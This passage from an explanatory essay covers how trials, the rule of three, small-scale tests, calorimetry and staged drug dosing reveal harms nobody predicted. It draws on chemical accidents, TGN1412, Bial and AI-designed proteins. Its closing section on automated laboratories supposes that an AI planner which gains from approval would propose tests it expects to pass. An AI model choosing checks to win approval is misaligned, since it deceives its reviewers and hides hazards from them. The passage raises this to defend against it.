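Monitors of that kind watch a plan that is already running. A reviewer can also test a plan beforehand without knowing the science behind the result. A calculation uses only the summary $f(s)$, but a trial runs on the full state $s$, which includes every variable the model leaves out. Someone who ran AAAB in a small, sealed copy of the plant would see the harm even if they had never heard of the residue, and they could reject the plan without knowing the cause.

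A trial can only reveal an unmodelled effect if four conditions hold:

- The missing variable has to take the values in the trial that it will take in the plan. Running AAA in one clean vessel and B in another would give two harmless results.
- The harm has to appear before the reviewer decides.
- Someone has to measure it.
- A failed trial has to be survivable.

Thompson's evolved circuit worked perfectly within five degrees of its usual temperature but failed outside that range, which shows how easily a trial can miss a variable. Delay is a greater problem for products such as chlorofluorocarbons, whose use grows while their harm is still invisible. If use doubles every year and the harm takes ten years to show, use will have grown by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by the time the first signs appear.

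A December 2020 accident in West Virginia was in effect a trial that failed the last condition. A contract manufacturer, Optima Belle, was drying a chemical for another company by a method that was new to both. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Chemical Decomposition Reaction and Explosion at Optima Belle LLC* (2023), the two companies "essentially conducted an experiment" at full production scale, with no laboratory or pilot run first. The dryer exploded and killed an employee. The batch showed that the chemical could decompose at a far lower temperature than the companies had assumed, but tests on small samples would probably have shown this too.

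### How much a clean record proves

Even a realistic trial can miss a harm that happens only occasionally. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The rule of three applies when n trials have produced no failures. If the true failure rate were above $3/n$, the probability of seeing at least one failure would have been about 95 per cent or more. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

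T2 Laboratories made 174 batches before the one that exploded. The rule gives an upper limit of $3/174$, or about 1.7 per cent per batch. At three batches a week, that rate would mean an explosion about every 19 weeks. So 174 batches were too few to rule out a risk that nobody would accept, and ruling out smaller risks takes much longer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at three runs a week |
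|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 10 weeks |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 2 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 19 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | about 19,000 years |

The rule also assumes that the runs are alike, and T2's were not. The recipe changed in each of the first ten batches, and only 133 of the 174 batches were as large as the one that exploded. Counting only those 133 raises the limit to 2.3 per cent.

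The cooling matters more than either of these differences. If it failed in one batch out of 200 and an explosion always followed, T2 would still have had a 42 per cent chance of completing 174 batches safely. A single small-scale test without cooling would have exposed the danger. A reviewer will often learn more from one trial under the conditions that seem most likely to cause trouble than from another hundred ordinary runs.

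In other cases the rule is too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits may backfire when people use them to make decisions. Suppose an old process has an accident in one run out of 100, and a new process has had 30 clean runs. The rule gives the new process an upper limit of 10 per cent on its accident rate. A reviewer who compared 10 per cent with 1 per cent would keep the old process, even if everything else known about the new one suggested that it was safer.

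The paper recommends starting from a prior probability that uses all the available information, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". Priors meant to express ignorance can give different answers. After 174 clean runs, two common ones give expected failure rates of 0.57 and 0.29 per cent. At T2, a candid prior would have reflected the three early batches that produced unexpected heat, which the rule of three leaves out because none of them exploded.

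### From a flask to a reactor

A small-scale trial is safer, but it may change a variable that the outcome depends on. T2's chemist developed the process in a one-litre vessel that never needed cooling and occasionally needed heating. The production reactor held 2,450 gallons (about 9,270 litres).

A reaction produces heat throughout the mixture but loses it only through the surface. If a vessel keeps its shape while its volume grows by a factor $k$, its surface grows by only $k^{2/3}$. The surface available to each litre therefore changes by a factor of

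$$\frac{k^{2/3}}{k} = k^{-1/3} = 9{,}270^{-1/3} \approx \frac{1}{21}.$$

If the flask's contents settle at 10 degrees above their surroundings, the reactor's contents would have to be 210 degrees above theirs to lose heat as fast per litre. Most reactions speed up as they get hotter, so the mixture in the reactor might never reach a stable temperature. The figure of 21 is only a rough guide to T2, because its two vessels were not the same shape and the large one had a cooling jacket. But the difference in heat loss explains why about 110 uneventful laboratory batches were such poor evidence about the plant. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that it also found companies in other investigations that had dangerously underestimated full-scale temperatures because they relied on laboratory tests.

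Testing at intermediate sizes helps. Going from one litre to 10,000 in four tenfold steps reduces the surface per litre by a factor of about 2.2 each time, so a company that measures the temperature at every step can see the trend before it becomes dangerous. The company also has to keep the process the same. MFG Chemical, in Georgia, made three trial batches in a 30-gallon vessel in 2004 and then used a different recipe for its first full-size batch. The reaction ran out of control and released a toxic cloud that sent 154 people to hospital. MFG had designed its laboratory tests to increase the yield and reduce costs, and they did not reveal a second reaction in the process that gave off a lot of heat.

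A much smaller change can also be dangerous. In 2006, Synthron, a company in North Carolina, received an order for slightly more of a paint additive than its normal recipe produced. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the managers scaled up the recipe in a way that more than doubled how fast it released heat, and the cooling equipment could not keep up. The explosion killed one worker and injured 14. If the managers had judged the new batch by its size, they could have seen little reason to worry.

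### Finding heat that nobody predicted

Safety laboratories can avoid much of the problem of scale with calorimetry, the measurement of heat. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, describes the usual method, in which a laboratory heats a sample in steps until it begins to release heat of its own. The equipment keeps heat from escaping through the walls, so a small sample behaves more like the contents of a large vessel. Nobody has to know in advance which reaction will occur, because the thermometer will detect any reaction that produces enough heat.

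The U.S. Chemical Safety Board commissioned 12 such tests of T2's mixture after the explosion. Eight used open containers, from which some liquid evaporated and carried heat away. These tests revealed an unwanted second reaction, but not how violent it could become. The other four used sealed containers. Three of these burst and the fourth leaked. One that burst lacked the ingredient that was supposed to react in this step, which suggested that the solvent was involved.

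T2's owners could have discovered the second reaction in the same way, without understanding its chemistry. They would have had to heat the sample beyond the normal operating range, and seal the container to see the full danger. Choosing those conditions takes some judgement, but a reviewer can largely work them out by asking what would happen if the cooling failed or the vent stuck shut.

Someone can also use the results without knowing what caused them. ACS GCIPR's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading*, a teaching page from an American Chemical Society group that works with drug companies, gives a general rule that operators should keep batch reactors at least 100°C below the temperature at which the dangerous heating starts. T2 routinely ran much closer to that temperature.

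A calorimeter measures only heat and pressure, so it would not detect a slow poison. CFC-12 is so stable that it would presumably have passed. The method works well for runaway reactions because they all share one measurable sign, whatever their chemistry. Harm to living things has no such single sign, so drug trials need a different approach.

### One volunteer before the rest

Animals and cells can only partly substitute for people in drug tests, so eventually someone has to be the first to take a new drug. The rules for these first human trials are a well-developed form of staged execution, which means carrying out a plan in small steps, with measurement and a chance to stop after each.

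After the TGN1412 trial in 2006, the British health secretary set up a panel led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. The panel made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). One was that similar trials should give the first dose to only one person, then wait long enough for adverse reactions to develop before giving it to anyone else (Pharmafile, *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*). The Royal Society also recommended starting with a smaller test dose and leaving suitable intervals between doses and between people. The reactions to TGN1412 appeared within hours, so waiting a day after the first man would have spared the other five.

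Testing a drug on a single volunteer is a good way to detect only harms that affect most people. TGN1412 injured everyone who took it. If a drug seriously harms one person in ten, the first volunteer has a 90 per cent chance of being fine. Even if 30 volunteers had no reaction, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as about 10 per cent.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued rules for first human trials in 2007 and later revised them. Its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) gives several starting points for choosing the first dose. One is the highest dose that caused no observed harm in a relevant animal. Another is the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, which developers estimate partly from tests on human cells. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose at which the drug is expected to work. Developers then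 generally reduce the dose further by a safety factor, based on considerations such as how new the drug is, how well the animals represent people and whether the effects are long-lasting.

Some of this advice addresses the mistake made with TGN1412. EMA warns that close similarity between a drug's target in animals and in people does "not necessarily imply comparable effects". It also recommends comparing how the target is distributed among tissues, the variable missing in 2006. This advice is useful for similar drugs, but the general precautions of a low dose and a pause matter more for a new kind of surprise.

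The trial's written plan must state in advance the largest increase allowed from one group to the next, the maximum number of groups and the highest exposure. To see why the size of the increase matters, suppose a drug becomes harmful above some unknown threshold dose, and each dose is $r$ times the one before. The first harmful dose is then at most $r$ times the threshold. If the dose doubles each time, nobody receives more than twice the threshold before the harm appears, whereas tenfold increases could take someone to ten times the threshold. Smaller increases take longer, since reaching 1,000 times the starting dose takes ten doublings but only three tenfold increases.

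The EMA therefore wants developers to raise doses in smaller steps if the effects rise steeply with the dose. They should also consider how reliably doctors can detect harm before it becomes serious or irreversible. A slow infusion may be better than a quick injection, because staff can stop it partway through.

These precautions did not prevent a disaster in France. Van Bael & Bellis' *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017) recounts that a trial of a pain drug from the Portuguese company Bial killed one healthy volunteer and seriously injured five others, which prompted EMA to revise its rules. The statisticians Grieve and Senn and their colleagues compared the approved plan for the trial with the findings of the French investigations and identified six problem areas, including the interval between doses, the rules for stopping and the availability of results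 on how the drug moved through the body. Dividing a trial into stages protects volunteers only if someone examines the results of each stage before the next begins.

Repeated doses raise the same difficulty as the residue left by step A, because a drug may build up in the body even if each dose is safe on its own. To address this, EMA says that earlier single doses should normally have produced at least as much exposure as the repeated doses will. This works if the harm depends on the amount of drug in the body at one time or on the total exposure. It can fail if each dose does a little damage that remains after the drug has gone, because volunteers who took only one dose would not have accumulated that damage.

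### Sorting designs that nobody can predict

Drug trials are slow because every failure may injure someone. When failures are inexpensive and harmless, a laboratory can test hundreds of candidates and keep the ones that work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes an example in which the company's general-purpose AI models used reasoning and code to design new proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes.

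In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five human proteins. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of them, and that 35 (10.9 per cent) showed evidence of binding. Every target had at least one success, but one target accounted for 18 of the 35 and another for only one. Specialised models had already supplied the amino-acid sequences and filtered out weaker candidates, yet about nine in ten of the proteins tested showed no evidence of binding, and nobody could tell which ones would fail until the laboratory tested them.

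For comparison, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a 19 per cent success rate from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. Either rate is high enough to be useful. If each design independently has a 10.9 per cent chance of binding, ten designs give a 68 per cent chance of at least one success, and 40 give a 99 per cent chance. For finding a design that binds, testing can replace much of the understanding that the designers lack.

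Safety is harder to test this way, because one success is enough to find a protein that binds, but showing that it is safe requires ruling out every kind of harm it might do. The binding test measured only the intended function. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on potency or toxicity, and oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists specificity, stability, biological activity and safety among the properties left for later tests. Selecting for binding might even favour some side effects, since a protein that sticks to many different molecules could do well in a test of whether it sticks to one of them.

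The models succeeded much more often when they redesigned parts of antibodies that already worked. In one set, 128 of 182 designs bound, and in another, 179 of 272 did. A reviewer can also assess these designs with more confidence, because the original antibody may have a safety record. That record can't establish that the new design is safe, since a change small enough to preserve binding could still alter something nobody measured.

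### Laboratories that run themselves

In an automated laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, so the planner also decides what to test and can run far more trials than a human team. Suppose such a laboratory does 1,000 experiments a day and one in 100,000 is dangerous. On average, it would run a dangerous experiment about every 100 days. After a month without an accident, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the rate of dangerous experiments, but even that limit assumes that the experiments are alike. The software is likely to choose each experiment because it differs from earlier ones, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety here than in a factory that repeats one recipe.

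The most dependable safeguards for such a laboratory are therefore those that do not require anyone to predict the result. The operators can keep samples so small that the enclosure would contain the worst plausible reaction. They can require calorimetry before any increase in scale, and fit temperature and pressure cut-offs that the software cannot change. They can also have a person approve each increase, although that person will also have a coarse model.

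Relying on the planner to recognise hazards would be less dependable, given how AI models did on the less structured questions in the LABSHIELD tests. A planner that gains from approval also has a reason to propose tests it expects to pass, so the reviewer should choose some tests independently, including a few at random.

Robots can also miss harm that a person would notice by accident. A chemist may see an odd colour or feel that a vessel is warm, but an automated system records only what its sensors measure. Adding a few cheap, general-purpose sensors, such as cameras, thermometers and scales, would make unexpected effects easier to detect, but someone still has to look at the readings that did not affect the score. Reused equipment needs particular attention because traces from one experiment can affect the next, and a test that starts with a clean vessel will not show this.
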